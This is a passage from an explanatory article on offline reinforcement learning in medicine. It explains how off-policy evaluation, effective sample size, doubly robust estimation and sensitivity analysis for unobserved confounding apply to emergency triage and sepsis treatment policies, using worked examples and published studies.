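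Luo and colleagues do see some promise. In patients whose risk of death fell quickly but unevenly, conservative Q-learning scored −1.90, against −3.01 for imitation and −3.41 for the doctors, and it agreed with the doctors slightly more often than imitation did. This is the study's best result for reinforcement learning, but random doses also beat the doctors in that group, scoring −3.14. The researchers examined 12 groups, and with that many comparisons some good results will occur by chance.

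### Learning from recorded triage levels

No substantial published study appears to have used offline Q-learning on real emergency triage levels and judged those levels by patient outcomes. Researchers have applied offline reinforcement learning to fluids, vasopressors, diuretics and other treatments, where the action is a dose that acts directly on the body. A triage level affects the patient only through how staff respond to it, mainly how soon they see the patient.

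The effect of a triage level therefore depends on the queue. On a quiet night, a patient at level 3 may see a doctor as quickly as one at level 2, in which case the choice between them makes no difference. The program would need a measure of how crowded the department was, but Coggan and colleagues could account for crowding in the Boston data only through the time of day.

Deaths in the department are too rare to serve as the reward. The Boston dataset covers 389,835 visits and records only 61 deaths among those that did not end in admission. Serious mistakes are also rare, so there are few to learn from. Nurses had assigned level 4 or 5 to only 539 of the 138,326 visits that ended in admission.

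Researchers could use a more common outcome, such as admission or the interventions in the Kaiser audit. But staff decide who is admitted and who receives those interventions, and the triage level may influence their decisions. Sax and colleagues suggest that when nurses fail to identify low-risk patients, doctors may order more tests for those patients. If so, a program rewarded for matching the triage level to later care would be rewarded for overtriage that had led to unnecessary tests.

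## Estimating a policy's worth from old decisions

No clinician has yet followed a policy newly trained on hospital records. To estimate how patients would fare under it, researchers use off-policy evaluation: they find recorded cases in which clinicians happened to do what the policy would have done, and use those patients' outcomes. In a study by Luo and colleagues, such calculations sometimes scored random doses above learned policies.

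### One decision, 1,000 patients

Suppose 1,000 similar patients came to an emergency department, and clinicians treated 900 immediately and made 100 wait. The candidate policy would make every patient wait, so only 100 records show what happens under it. If one of those 100 patients died, the estimated death rate is 1%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.03% to 5.4%. If all 1,000 had waited and ten had died, the estimate would also be 1%, but the interval would be about 0.5% to 1.8%. If 2% of patients treated immediately die, 100 records are too few to show whether waiting is better or worse.

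The *effective sample size* is the number of equally weighted records that would carry as much information as the weighted ones. Here it is 100, though a paper's abstract might report 1,000.

The calculation also needs *overlap*, which means that for each action the candidate policy would take, clinicians must sometimes have taken that action with similar patients. If the policy would make a patient wait but clinicians never made similar patients wait, there would be no outcomes to use, and any estimate would depend on an assumption about what happens when such patients wait.

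### Importance sampling

Importance sampling extends this matching to policies that choose different actions with different probabilities, and to patients who need several decisions. Each record gets a weight:

$$w_i=\prod_{t=1}^{T}\frac{\pi(a_t\mid s_t)}{b(a_t\mid s_t)}, \qquad \hat V_{\text{IS}}=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i\,G_i$$

Here *π* is the probability that the candidate policy would take the recorded action, *b* is the probability that clinicians would, and *G<sub>i</sub>* is the total reward in record *i*. In the example, each patient who waited has a weight of 1 ÷ 0.1 = 10, and each treated patient has a weight of 0. With a reward of 1 for survival, the estimate is 10 × 99 ÷ 1,000 = 0.99.

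This estimate is right on average if there is overlap, the probabilities are correct, and the data include everything that influenced both the decision and the outcome. But it can be badly wrong in any one dataset. Suppose clinicians make such patients wait 10% of the time, but by chance 110 of these 1,000 waited and 109 of them survived. The estimated survival rate is then 10 × 109 ÷ 1,000, or 109%.

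*Weighted importance sampling* avoids that absurdity by dividing by the sum of the weights instead of the number of records:

$$\hat V_{\text{WIS}}=\frac{\sum_i w_i\,G_i}{\sum_i w_i}$$

This gives 1,090 ÷ 1,100, or 99.1%. The result always lies between the worst and best recorded outcomes, so it looks plausible even when almost no data support it. If only one record has weight, the estimate is that patient's outcome. The formula is also biased in small samples. In *Doubly Robust Off-policy Value Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning*, Jiang and Li (2015) note that it converges on the right answer as records accumulate and varies less than the plain version. A step-wise variant weights each reward only by the decisions made up to that point, but this helps little if the only reward is survival at the end.

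Weighted importance sampling remains common. *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (2026) used it to compare a sepsis policy with clinicians on 6,928 patients not used in training, and resampled those patients 10,000 times to get a confidence interval. Resampling can show how much the estimate depends on which patients are in the data, but it cannot make up for kinds of patients or decisions that the data lack. *EHR-MPC* (2026), another sepsis study, included the estimate so that its results could be compared with earlier work, but acknowledged that the estimate has high variance when the learned policy differs substantially from the clinicians'.

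Jiang and Li assume that the behaviour policy is known. In a hospital nobody has written it down, so researchers must estimate *b* from the same kind of records. Errors in this estimate matter most for rare actions. If clinicians take an action 2% of the time and the researchers' model estimates 1%, the data from each patient who received it gets twice the weight it should.

### Ten decisions in a row

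Most of the difficulty in evaluating a policy from old decisions comes from multiplying probabilities across a patient's decisions. Suppose each patient needs ten decisions and clinicians agree with the candidate policy half the time at each one. The chance that a record matches the policy throughout is (1/2)<sup>10</sup>, or about one in 1,000, so a hospital with 100,000 records would have about 98 that match. With 90% agreement at each step, about 35% of records would match, so a policy that stays close to current practice is much easier to evaluate.

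The surviving records may also have very unequal weights. The standard formula for effective sample size takes this into account:

$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{\left(\sum_i w_i\right)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2}$$

A hundred records with a weight of 10 each give 1,000² ÷ 10,000 = 100, as before. But if 99 records have a weight of 1 and one has a weight of 99, the answer is about 4, because one patient's record carries half of the total weight.

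*Confounding Masquerading as Improvement* (2026) gives a real case from a large stroke registry. The researchers used conservative Q-learning, which discourages unusual actions, to learn a policy for drugs that prevent blood clots. The evaluation covered 44,894 patients, but the effective sample size was 93.6, or 0.21% of that number, well below the 10% the study cites as a common minimum for a reliable estimate. The largest weight was 9.8 × 10<sup>14</sup>. Ten matching decisions that clinicians each made about one time in 30 would produce a weight of that order.

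### Fitted Q-evaluation

The multiplication disappears if researchers estimate Q-values for the candidate policy instead of looking for matching records. Le, Voloshin and Yue (2019), in *Batch Policy Learning under Constraints*, introduced a simple way to do this, called fitted Q-evaluation:

1. Start with an arbitrary estimate, *Q*<sub>0</sub>.
2. For every recorded step, add the reward to the discounted value of what the candidate policy would do next:

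$$y_i=r_i+\gamma\sum_{a'}\pi(a'\mid s_i')\,Q_{k-1}(s_i',a')$$

3. Fit a new model, *Q<sub>k</sub>*, that predicts these targets from the recorded states and actions.
4. Repeat, then average the Q-values of the policy's chosen actions over the patients' starting states.

Q-learning uses the value of the best next action in its target. Fitted Q-evaluation instead uses the value of the next action the candidate policy would choose, because the aim is to estimate that policy's value, not to improve it.

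Every record contributes, including those in which the clinician disagreed with the policy, so the estimates vary much less. But the fitted model must be accurate for actions that clinicians seldom took. If no patient in the data with crushing chest pain had to wait, the model will still estimate the value of making such a patient wait by extrapolating from patients with milder complaints. Any error in that value then spreads to earlier steps, because their targets include it.

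Le and colleagues found that their method outperformed other popular estimators, especially on a complex simulated driving task. Researchers can check an estimate by running the policy in a simulator, but they can't do this with hospital records, and Jiang and Li warn that the bias of a fitted model is generally hard to quantify from the data.

### The doubly robust estimator

The doubly robust estimator starts with a model's prediction and uses importance weights to correct it. For a single decision, it is

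$$\hat V_{\text{DR}}=\frac{1}{n}\sum_i\left[\sum_a \pi(a\mid s_i)\,\hat Q(s_i,a)+w_i\bigl(r_i-\hat Q(s_i,a_i)\bigr)\right]$$

The first term in the brackets is the predicted result of following the policy. The second is the model's error on the recorded decision, multiplied by the weight. In a large enough sample, the estimate is right if either the model or the estimated probabilities are right, which explains the name.

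Suppose the model predicts 98% survival for patients who wait. In the sample where 110 patients waited and 109 survived, it predicts 107.8 survivors, which is 1.2 too few. The correction is 10 × 1.2 ÷ 1,000 = 0.012, or 1.2 percentage points, which raises the estimate from 98% to 99.2%. A good model therefore removes most of the error that produced the estimate of 109%. With a bad model that predicts 50% survival, the correction is 54 percentage points, which gives an impossible estimate of 104%.

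For a sequence of decisions, the researchers apply the same correction backwards from the last step:

$$V_t=\hat V(s_t)+\rho_t\bigl(r_t+\gamma V_{t+1}-\hat Q(s_t,a_t)\bigr)$$

Here *ρ<sub>t</sub>* is the ratio *π*/*b* at step *t*, and *V̂* is the model's estimate of the value of following the policy from that state. The ratios still multiply as the calculation moves back through the steps. Sonabend-W, Lu and colleagues (2020) point out in *Expert-Supervised Reinforcement Learning for Offline Policy Learning and Evaluation* that a few episodes may therefore determine the estimate. The estimator offers no protection if both the model and the probabilities are wrong.

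Researchers sometimes cap the weights to keep them from becoming too large. In the stroke study, with weights capped at 10, the improvements estimated by the doubly robust method and fitted Q-evaluation differed by 0.055, well above the study's tolerance of 0.02. The difference fell to 0.007 after the researchers adjusted the reward for confounding. Agreement between the two estimates is a useful check, but capping shrinks the correction that separates them, so some of the agreement may come from the cap.

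### How the estimates misled in sepsis

Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues (2018), in *Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings*, tested these estimators on records of 19,275 intensive-care patients with sepsis. The set-up was close to the AI Clinician's, including the four-hour steps. The reward was +100 for survival and −100 for death, discounted by 5% per step. They split the patients at random 50 times, each time training a policy on 80% and evaluating it on the other 20%.

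Of the 3,855 test patients, on average only 25 had received exactly the treatment the learned policy would have chosen at every step. The researchers call this count the effective sample size. The formula above would give the same number or a lower one, because the 25 may have had unequal weights. These patients also had shorter stays, averaging 3.7 steps, or about 15 hours, compared with 13 steps, or 52 hours, for the whole group. Long stays give clinicians more chances to disagree with the policy, so the evaluation leaves out patients with complicated illnesses.

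The estimate was unreliable even for a policy that always chose the physicians' most common action. That policy matched only 167 patients, because individual physicians often depart from the most common choice.

The unweighted estimates were wrong by many orders of magnitude, even though the true value had to lie between −100 and +100. The weighted estimates looked reasonable, but one of them gave its highest score to a policy of never treating anybody. The only records that match this policy are from patients who received neither fluids nor vasopressors. Clinicians had withheld these treatments because the patients were less ill, so their survival inflated the policy's score.

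A model fitted to the records overestimated the learned policy's value. Physicians' treatment was worth about 30 on this scale, and the value would have been about 51 if every patient had survived after a stay of average length. The model's estimate for the learned policy was 70, which would require that nobody died and that stays were about half the average length. A doubly robust estimate that used this model was higher for the learned policy than for the physicians, but an estimator that didn't use the model showed no such advantage.

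Gottesman and colleagues also examined an informal check used in several sepsis studies, which plots the death rate against the gap between the dose a patient received and the dose the policy recommended. The curve is typically U-shaped, with the fewest deaths where the gap is zero. This is weak evidence for the policy, because Gottesman and colleagues got similar curves for random doses and for no treatment, and for vasopressors the three curves were indistinguishable. One reason is that sicker patients receive larger doses and die more often. Most doses the policies could recommend were tiny compared with the largest doses patients received, so nearly every policy looked like "no treatment" on the plot.

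Small technical choices also changed the learned policy. The researchers had grouped patients in similar condition into 100 clusters. When they repeated the clustering from a different random start, the new policy agreed with the original on only 26% of treatment choices. With 25 matching patients, no estimator could have shown which policy was better.

*Guidelines for reinforcement learning in healthcare* (Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues, 2019), a shorter commentary for clinicians, concludes that learning from records will be most reliable for refining existing practice and least reliable for discovering new treatments. This is because the effective sample is larger when a policy stays close to what clinicians already do.

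### Which comparisons the records can settle

*Which Comparisons Can a Clinical Offline RL Benchmark Support?* (Alif, Mustari and Afrin, 2026) measures how much estimates of a policy's worth depend on assumptions about rarely used treatments. It uses ICU-Sepsis, a simulator that other researchers built from intensive-care records as a shared task for testing policies. The simulator has 713 patient states and 25 treatments, or 17,825 combinations. Clinicians had used only 2,238 of these more than 20 times, so the simulator's designers had to assume what happens next for the other 87%. By default, a rarely used treatment works as well as the average of the treatments commonly used in that state.

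The table shows estimated survival, in per cent, under that assumption and under the two extremes.

| Policy | Chance of using a rare treatment | Rare treatments always kill | Rare treatments are average | Rare treatments always save |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best policy using only common treatments | 0 | 87.5 | 87.5 | 87.5 |
| A Q-learning method, common treatments only | 0 | 80.3 | 80.3 | 80.3 |
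| The same method, unrestricted | 13.3 | 70.5 | 80.2 | 83.8 |
| Clinicians | 47.6 | 41.6 | 78.2 | 89.2 |
| Random treatment | 98.9 | 0.8 | 78.0 | 99.7 |

Under the default assumption, random treatment looks almost as good as clinicians' treatment, but its true value could be almost anything. The wide range for clinicians is partly an artefact of the simulator, since in the original records we can count how many of their patients survived.

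One policy is certain to be better than another if its lowest possible value exceeds the other's highest. Alif and colleagues compared policies from 20 learning methods. When at least one policy in a pair used rare treatments, the data showed which was better in only 6.6% of comparisons. Assuming that rare treatments are no better than average raised this to 46.3%. Half of the results that depended on this assumption no longer held once the rare treatments had just 9% of their greatest possible hidden benefit.

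On another sepsis simulator, where the researchers knew the effect of every treatment, the method marked 152,237 comparisons as settled, and all were correct. When they had to estimate the effects of common treatments from limited data, as they would in a hospital, about one in ten settled comparisons was wrong.

### Picking the best of many policies

Researchers usually evaluate several policies, trained with different rewards, learning methods and settings, and report the one with the highest estimate. That estimate will usually be too high, because the top policy often ranks first partly through chance error in its estimate, even if it is also a good policy.

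In *Towards more efficient and robust evaluation of sepsis treatment*, Yu and Huang (2023) used records of 14,012 patients to train sepsis policies on seven rewards, and compared the policies by a doubly robust estimate. The estimated death rates ranged from 11.3% to 17.2%, compared with 14.5% for the clinicians. Yu and Huang conclude that learned treatment could reduce mortality by a large margin.

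Suppose instead that all seven policies were as good as the clinicians, and that each estimate had an independent standard error of two percentage points. The policy with the best estimate would then look about 2.7 points better than it was, with an estimated death rate of 11.8%. The best of 100 policies would look five points better. Yu and Huang report error margins of about half a point, and if these captured all the uncertainty, luck would explain only about 0.7 points. But a standard error of half a point at this death rate normally requires about 5,000 equally weighted patients, and a policy that makes a new choice every hour is unlikely to match the clinicians' decisions for that many. It is also odd that the best policy used a combination of two rewards that had separately produced estimates of 17.2% and 14.7%, both worse than the clinicians.

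Choosing the policy with the best estimate also favours policies with little evidence behind them. If the true death rate is 20%, an estimate from an effective sample of 2,000 patients has a standard error of about 0.9 percentage points, while one from an effective sample of 25 has a standard error of 8 points. If a researcher ranks many equally good policies and reports the top one, it is likely to have a tiny effective sample, because such policies will crowd both the top and the bottom of the list.

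The remedy is to evaluate the chosen policy again on records that were not used to train or choose it. Jiang and Li state that, for the estimate to be unbiased, the policy must not depend on the records used to evaluate it. Splitting the data this way leaves fewer patients for each stage, which is a problem when only a few dozen were treated as the policy recommends. Fresh records from the same hospital also correct only for luck in the choice of policy. A policy of never treating anybody would still score well, because the patients whom clinicians left untreated would still be the healthier ones.

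### What the estimates are good for

Gottesman and colleagues call hospital records a gold mine, and argue that ignoring data that could improve patients' health would also be unethical. They propose using the records to find out which of clinicians' existing decisions work best.

For that purpose, a policy can assign probabilities to several options instead of always choosing one. In the earlier example of 1,000 patients, clinicians made 10% wait. A policy that makes 20% wait gives those who waited a weight of 2 and the others a weight of 0.89, for an effective sample size of 900. If the policy makes everyone wait, the effective sample size is 100. The records can therefore be used to estimate the effect of a modest change fairly precisely, and a hospital could make the change in stages, collecting new data at each one.

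Off-policy evaluation can also rule out policies with little effort. If the effective sample size is 25, the records do not support the policy, whatever its estimated value. *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (Steier, 2025), a survey of the theory, treats adequate data coverage as a condition for using a policy. If the data don't cover the situations a policy would lead to, no method can guarantee an improvement without further assumptions. When coverage is poor, Steier recommends reporting a range instead of a single value and holding back the policy until more data are available.

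A policy can also look worse than current care when there is plenty of data. If 1% of patients die under current care, but 30 of 1,000 equally weighted patients whose care matched the policy died, the 95% confidence interval for the policy's death rate is about 2.0% to 4.3%, entirely above the current rate. The matching patients may have been sicker, but nobody should try the policy before finding out whether they were.

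Sonabend-W and colleagues build a similar test into the learning. Their program departs from the clinicians' usual action only if, given the records, the probability that the alternative is better exceeds a threshold set by the user. Unlike the fixed penalty in conservative Q-learning, this test depends on how much evidence there is.

### When triage is a single decision

Much of this improves when the episode ends after a nurse assigns one urgency level. The weight then has only one ratio, so the effective sample no longer shrinks with every step. Fitted Q-evaluation simply predicts the outcome from the patient's condition and triage level, and errors cannot spread backwards because there are no later decisions.

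A large health system can then have enough records. Suppose 1% of a certain group of patients suffer serious harm at level 3, and researchers want an 80% chance of detecting the difference if level 2 would halve that rate. They need about 4,700 effective records at each level. If nurses assign one in ten of these patients to level 2, researchers need about 47,000 similar visits. Kaiser's records cover more than five million visits.

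The effective sample has to come from patients whose level the policy would change. A policy that agrees with nurses in 95% of visits has a large effective sample overall, but its value depends on the other 5%, where overlap may be poor. Researchers should report the effective sample size separately for those 5% of visits, and for each urgency level within them. Even when triage is treated as a single decision, deaths in the waiting room are rare, and a nurse's reason for choosing an unusual level for a particular patient may be unknown.

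Triage becomes a series of decisions when staff reassess waiting patients or when the program can ask questions first. If the program chooses whom to treat next, no two-week period in the records will match all of its choices.

Even for a single rating, the estimators assume that one patient's outcome does not depend on the levels other patients receive, which is false in a busy department. For example, patients with a certain complaint may have done better in the records when a nurse put them at level 2, because they moved ahead of those at level 3. If a new policy put every such patient at level 2, they would compete with one another for the same doctors, and some of the recorded benefit would disappear.

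## When the record omits what the clinician saw

The estimators described so far assume no *unobserved confounders*, meaning that nothing missing from the data influenced both the clinician's decision and the patient's outcome. Triage seldom meets this assumption, because the nurse looks at the patient before measuring anything, and much of what the nurse notices is never recorded.

### A sign that nobody writes down

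Suppose 1,000 patients have identical records, with the same age, complaint and vital signs. Of these, 200 look pale, but nobody writes this down. Nurses send 90% of the pale patients straight to a doctor, but only 10% of the others. The table shows how many patients in each group would die on average.

| | Seen at once | Deaths | Waited | Deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pale | 180 | 18 (10%) | 20 | 4 (20%) |
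| Not pale | 80 | 0.8 (1%) | 720 | 14.4 (2%) |
| All, as recorded | 260 | 18.8 (7.2%) | 740 | 18.4 (2.5%) |

Waiting doubles the risk of death for both kinds of patient. But a program trained only on the bottom row learns to make everyone wait, because 7.2% of patients seen at once died, compared with 2.5% of those who waited. If the hospital followed that policy, 5.6% of patients would die, more than twice what the program predicts. If it saw everyone at once, 2.8% would die, compared with 3.7% under the nurses' own decisions.

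More data would not help. With a million such patients, the 95% confidence interval for the waiting policy would narrow to about 2.45% to 2.52%, but the estimate would still be wrong.

The usual checks would also miss this problem. Overlap is good, since nurses chose each option for at least a quarter of these patients, and the effective sample size for the waiting policy is large, at 740. The doubly robust estimator does not help, because its model and its probabilities both come from records that leave out pallor. Conservative Q-learning makes the problem slightly worse, because seeing the patient at once is the rarer action here.

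Off-policy evaluation needs overlap, which means that clinicians must have treated patients with similar records differently. The reason may be harmless, such as which nurse was on duty. But the nurse may also have responded to something that isn't in the record, and in that case the difference in treatment biases the estimate.

### Pneumonia patients with asthma

The best-known real case comes from a 1990s project that tried to identify pneumonia patients whom doctors could safely treat at home. *An evaluation of machine-learning methods for predicting pneumonia mortality* (Cooper, Aliferis and colleagues, 1997) compared eight prediction methods on 14,199 patients from 78 American hospitals. About 11% of the test patients died. For seven of the eight models, no more than two patients died among the tenth of test patients the model rated safest, about 435 people.

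However, all of these patients had been in hospital, so Cooper and colleagues had to assume, as they stated, that a patient with a very low risk of death in hospital would also have a very low risk at home.

*Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) recounts that a method that produced readable rules learned that a history of asthma lowers the risk of dying from pneumonia. The pattern was real because hospitals usually sent patients with asthma directly to intensive care, where treatment worked so well that they died less often than other pneumonia patients. A tool that sent them home as "low-risk" would have deprived them of the care that had reduced their deaths.

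The project's doctors gave that explanation, and *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, a later AAAS conference abstract, describes it as probable. The abstract adds that people with asthma probably notice breathing trouble and seek help sooner. The data could not confirm either reason, because the dataset's 46 variables describe the patients' condition, not their treatment.

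The project's most accurate models were neural networks, but the researchers judged them too risky for real patients and chose logistic regression, a simpler statistical method. Logistic regression had also learned to treat asthma as protective, but the researchers could see the weight it gave to asthma and change it. They knew ways to correct the neural networks for asthma too, but they worried because they could not find out what similar patterns the networks had learned. For example, pregnant women might also have done well because they received aggressive treatment.

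The worry was reasonable. Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues trained an interpretable model on the same patients, and it again associated asthma with lower risk. It did the same for chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain, and they suspect these patterns have the same cause as the asthma one.

Unlike pallor in the earlier example, asthma was in the data, but the models lacked the treatment that it had prompted. Lasko, Strobl and Stead (2023), in *Why Do Probabilistic Clinical Models Fail To Transport Between Sites?*, argue that the models estimated how likely a patient was to survive with the usual hospital care, while the researchers wanted to know how likely the patient was to survive at home. On this view, changing the weight for asthma by hand works around this mismatch without removing it.

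Lasko and colleagues are right about the asthma case, but asking the right question is not always enough. A Q-learning program would at least include intensive care as an action, and could compare asthma patients who received it with those who did not. If doctors had sent the patients who looked worst, however, the comparison would be biased, because the record omits signs the doctors saw, such as pallor.

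Testing the models on new patients from the same hospitals would not have exposed the error, because those patients received the same care. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (2023) concludes that developers should focus less on predictive performance and more on how a model changes treatment and outcomes. Cooper and colleagues had proposed a way to test those effects. They wrote that randomly sending pneumonia patients home would be unethical, but researchers could randomise clinicians to have the tool or not and compare how their patients fared.

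### A sepsis policy biased against treatment

Reinforcement learning has had the same problem in intensive care. *Offline reinforcement learning with uncertainty for treatment strategies in sepsis* used records of 21,189 intensive-care stays to learn doses of fluids and vasopressors. The researchers found that the method was biased against aggressive treatment. If the program groups very sick patients, who often die despite heavy treatment, with healthier patients who survived with little treatment, it learns to give the whole group little treatment.

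To address this, the researchers changed how the program groups patients. Ordinary clustering gives every variable similar importance, including those that hardly matter for treatment. The researchers first used canonical correlation analysis to find the weighted combinations of variables most closely related to the treatment patients received, their clinical state and whether they survived. They then sorted patients into 200 clusters using only the five strongest combinations.

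The new clusters separated patients in septic shock from the others more cleanly. Where a cluster still contained both groups, clinicians had given them more similar doses of vasopressors. The researchers think this suggests that the program now had more of the information the clinicians had used.

Some of the bias may remain. Even with the new clusters, the program estimated about the same value for clinicians' treatment as for almost no treatment, and the difference was not statistically significant. That is hard to believe if clinicians' treatment helps sick patients. The learned policy was also closer to the no-treatment policy than to the clinicians' own, although it gave patients in septic shock the largest volumes of fluid more often than clinicians had.

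The remedy can only make better use of what is in the record. It helps when the record distinguishes sicker patients from healthier ones but careless grouping has put them together. In the pallor example, all 1,000 records are identical, so no method of grouping could separate the pale patients from the rest.

### How strong would a hidden factor have to be?

Researchers who cannot remove the confounding can ask how strong it would have to be to change their conclusion. This method, called *sensitivity analysis*, goes back at least to a 1959 paper by Cornfield and colleagues on smoking and lung cancer. It gives a range of possible values for a policy instead of a single estimate.

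One widely used version, the marginal sensitivity model, limits how far a hidden factor can shift the odds of a decision. The odds are the probability that clinicians take an action divided by the probability that they don't. Hess, Frauen and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient and Sharp Off-Policy Learning under Unobserved Confounding*, use this version, which in the notation of the earlier formulas is

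$$\frac{1}{\Gamma}\;\le\;\frac{b(a\mid s,u)\,/\,[1-b(a\mid s,u)]}{b(a\mid s)\,/\,[1-b(a\mid s)]}\;\le\;\Gamma$$

Here *b* is the behaviour policy, *s* is what the record contains and *u* is what it leaves out. If Γ (gamma) is 1, the hidden factor has no influence on the decision. If Γ is 2, it can at most double or halve the odds.

In the pallor example, the overall odds that a patient goes straight in are 260 to 740, or 0.35. For a pale patient the odds are 90 to 10, or 9, which is about 26 times the overall odds. For the other patients they are about a third of the overall odds. The condition therefore holds only if Γ is at least about 26.

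To see how Γ produces a range, take the policy of making everyone wait. The hospital knows that 2.5% of the 740 patients who waited died. It does not know how many of the other 260 would have died if they had waited too. When deaths are rare, Γ limits that unknown rate to between 2.5% ÷ Γ and 2.5% × Γ. If a share *b* of patients received an action and a fraction *p* of them died, the death rate *V* from giving everybody that action satisfies

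$$b\,p+(1-b)\,\frac{p}{\Gamma}\;\le\;V\;\le\;b\,p+(1-b)\,\Gamma p$$

With Γ = 2, the upper limit for waiting is 0.74 × 2.5% + 0.26 × 5.0%, or 3.1%. When deaths are common, Γ*p* could exceed 100%, so a tighter upper limit applies, as in the bottom right entry of this table. The table shows death rates in per cent.

| Γ | Everyone waits | Everyone seen at once |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.5 | 7.2 |
| 2 | 2.2 to 3.1 | 4.6 to 12.6 |
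| 2.9 | 2.1 to 3.7 | 3.7 to 17.4 |
| 6 | 1.9 to 5.7 | 2.8 to 34.0 |
| 26 | 1.9 to 18.6 | 2.1 to 73.2 |

Waiting looks better whatever the hidden factor is, as long as Γ is below about 2.9. Above that, the ranges overlap and the records no longer show which policy is better. The threshold is the ratio of the two recorded death rates, 7.2% to 2.5%, so readers can calculate it from a published result of this kind.

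The ranges include the true death rates (5.6% and 2.8%) once Γ reaches about 5.8, well below 26. They are this wide because they allow for the worst possible hidden factor, one that separates patients who would die from those who would survive as sharply as Γ permits. Pallor separates them less sharply, since four in five pale patients survive even if they wait.

### A cautious program can still choose badly

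Hess and colleagues use these ranges to learn a policy, choosing the one with the best worst case. The ranges are *sharp*, meaning that nobody could narrow them without further assumptions.

In the pallor example, that rule still picks the harmful policy. At every Γ above 1 in the table, waiting has a better worst case than seeing everyone at once, because most patients waited and so the hospital has to guess fewer outcomes under waiting.

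*Policy Learning under Unobserved Confounding* (Jin, Xu and colleagues, 2025) also considers a different rule, which avoids this problem by judging a policy on its worst-case improvement over an existing one. The hospital knows that 3.7% of patients die under the nurses' decisions. Waiting has a lower worst-case death rate only if Γ is below 2.9, so a hospital that suspected stronger confounding would leave the decision to the nurses. The survey *Unifying Causal Reinforcement Learning* (2025) similarly describes acting only when the lower limit on a policy's benefit exceeds a set threshold.

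Hess and colleagues criticise an earlier method for falling back on its baseline as Γ rises. Their experiments used random treatment as the baseline, which has little merit as a fallback. A nurse who can see the patient would be a much better one.

Their method did well when confounding was strong. On simulated data with a true Γ of 6, its policy beat random treatment by 0.89 points, compared with 0.18 for an ordinary doubly robust method. But its caution was a disadvantage when confounding was weaker. With a true Γ of 2, the ordinary method gained 1.30 points over random treatment, and theirs gained 1.12.

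They also used data from a real randomised trial of aspirin and heparin, a drug that prevents clotting, in stroke patients. To create confounding, they deleted 60% of the untreated patients with above-average blood pressure and 60% of the aspirin patients with below-average blood pressure, then removed blood pressure from the data. Because the trial had assigned treatments at random, they could still measure how good each learned policy was. Their method produced the best policy of those they compared.

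### When a hidden factor affects every decision

Confounding grows quickly when clinicians make several decisions about the same patient. *Off-policy Policy Evaluation For Sequential Decisions Under Unobserved Confounding* (Namkoong, Keramati and colleagues, 2020) illustrates this with a case in which the decisions have no effect.

Suppose half of patients will recover and half won't, whatever treatment they get, and clinicians have a faint sense of who will recover. At each of ten decisions, they choose treatment A for 59% of the patients who will recover and 41% of those who won't. Of the patients who received A all ten times, 97% recover, compared with 3% of those who never received it. Even with unlimited data, off-policy evaluation would make A look like a near-certain cure.

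Namkoong and colleagues conclude that when hidden factors can affect every decision, the estimate is almost always open to question. They therefore study the easier case in which a hidden factor affects only one decision. Their main example is close to triage. An emergency physician told them that unrecorded factors often influence the first decision about antibiotics for sepsis. For instance, undiagnosed heart failure can delay the diagnosis. The researchers assume that after that decision, staff follow standard protocols using recorded measurements.

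They tested their bounds in a sepsis simulator, where they knew that giving antibiotics at the start was better than withholding them. When the true Γ was 5, their method could confirm this for any assumed Γ up to 5.6. A cruder method could confirm it only up to 1.75, so anyone relying on that method would have discarded a correct conclusion.

In a second simulation, of speech therapy for children with autism, the standard estimate favoured the worse of two plans. A Γ of 2 was enough that hidden factors alone could explain the worse plan's apparent advantage.

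Papers define Γ differently, so readers need to check the definition before comparing values. Hess and colleagues compare a patient's odds with the average for that record, which gives a Γ of 26 in the pallor example. Namkoong and colleagues compare two patients who differ only in the hidden factor. A pale patient's odds are 9 and those of a patient who isn't pale are 1/9, so Γ would be 81 under this definition.

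The assumption that unrecorded information affects only one decision is reasonable when a nurse assigns each patient's urgency level once. It does not hold when staff keep checking patients in the waiting room and moving them up the queue, because each check can reveal something new that nobody writes down.

### Who can justify a value of Γ?

Nobody can estimate Γ from the records, because it depends on something they don't contain. Someone has to choose it, and the choice can determine the result. In Jin and colleagues' analysis of Head Start, an American preschool programme, the standard method would enrol no children, while the method that allowed for confounding gave priority to children from poorer families whose mothers had less education.

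Namkoong and colleagues recommend asking the doctors who make the decisions. Doctors know what they look at, but they may not know how much it affects their decisions. A nurse could probably say that pale patients usually go straight in, but few nurses could say whether being pale multiplies the odds of going straight in by 5 or by 25.

Jin and colleagues suggest using the recorded variables to estimate how strong a hidden factor might be. Researchers leave out each variable in turn, measure how much the estimated odds of treatment change, and assume that the hidden factor would change them by about as much. This could badly understate the problem in triage, because the patient's general appearance is among the first things a nurse notices and may influence the decision more than any single recorded measurement.

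They also suggest comparing the results with those of a method that doesn't need the assumption. For a job-training programme, they used the random assignment of eligibility to make this comparison, and chose the smallest Γ at which the two sets of results no longer conflicted. Such a comparison is much better evidence than an opinion, but most hospitals have never randomised triage.

The Γ that gives the best policy also does not measure how strong the confounding is. In the stroke experiment, Hess and colleagues' method performed best with Γ set to 24, but the deletions correspond to a Γ of only about 2 if the four treatment groups were equally large and half the patients had above-average blood pressure.

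A hospital could learn more by collecting the missing information. If nurses noted pallor for a few weeks, researchers could calculate its effect on the odds directly and adjust for it. They would still have to allow for sweating, laboured breathing and everything else a nurse notices at a glance.

Until somebody does this, the most useful figure a study can report is the Γ at which its recommendation would change. Clinicians can then judge whether a hidden factor of that strength is plausible. Namkoong and colleagues call a Γ of 2 fairly small, and by that standard it would not take a large Γ to overturn the waiting policy. *Doubly valid and doubly sharp sensitivity analysis to unobserved confounding* (2026) extends such limits to the time until an event such as death, where these methods have developed more slowly.

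### What imitation loses

A program trained to imitate the nurses doesn't use outcomes, so it can't infer from the death rates that waiting is safer. But its input still doesn't include whether a patient is pale, so it can learn only that nurses send 26% of patients with this record straight in.

If the program always makes the nurses' most common choice, everyone waits, as they do under the program that learned from outcomes, and 56 of the 1,000 patients die. If it instead matches the nurses' proportions by sending in 26% of patients at random, 49 die. The nurses also send in 26%, but they know which patients to pick, so only 37 die.

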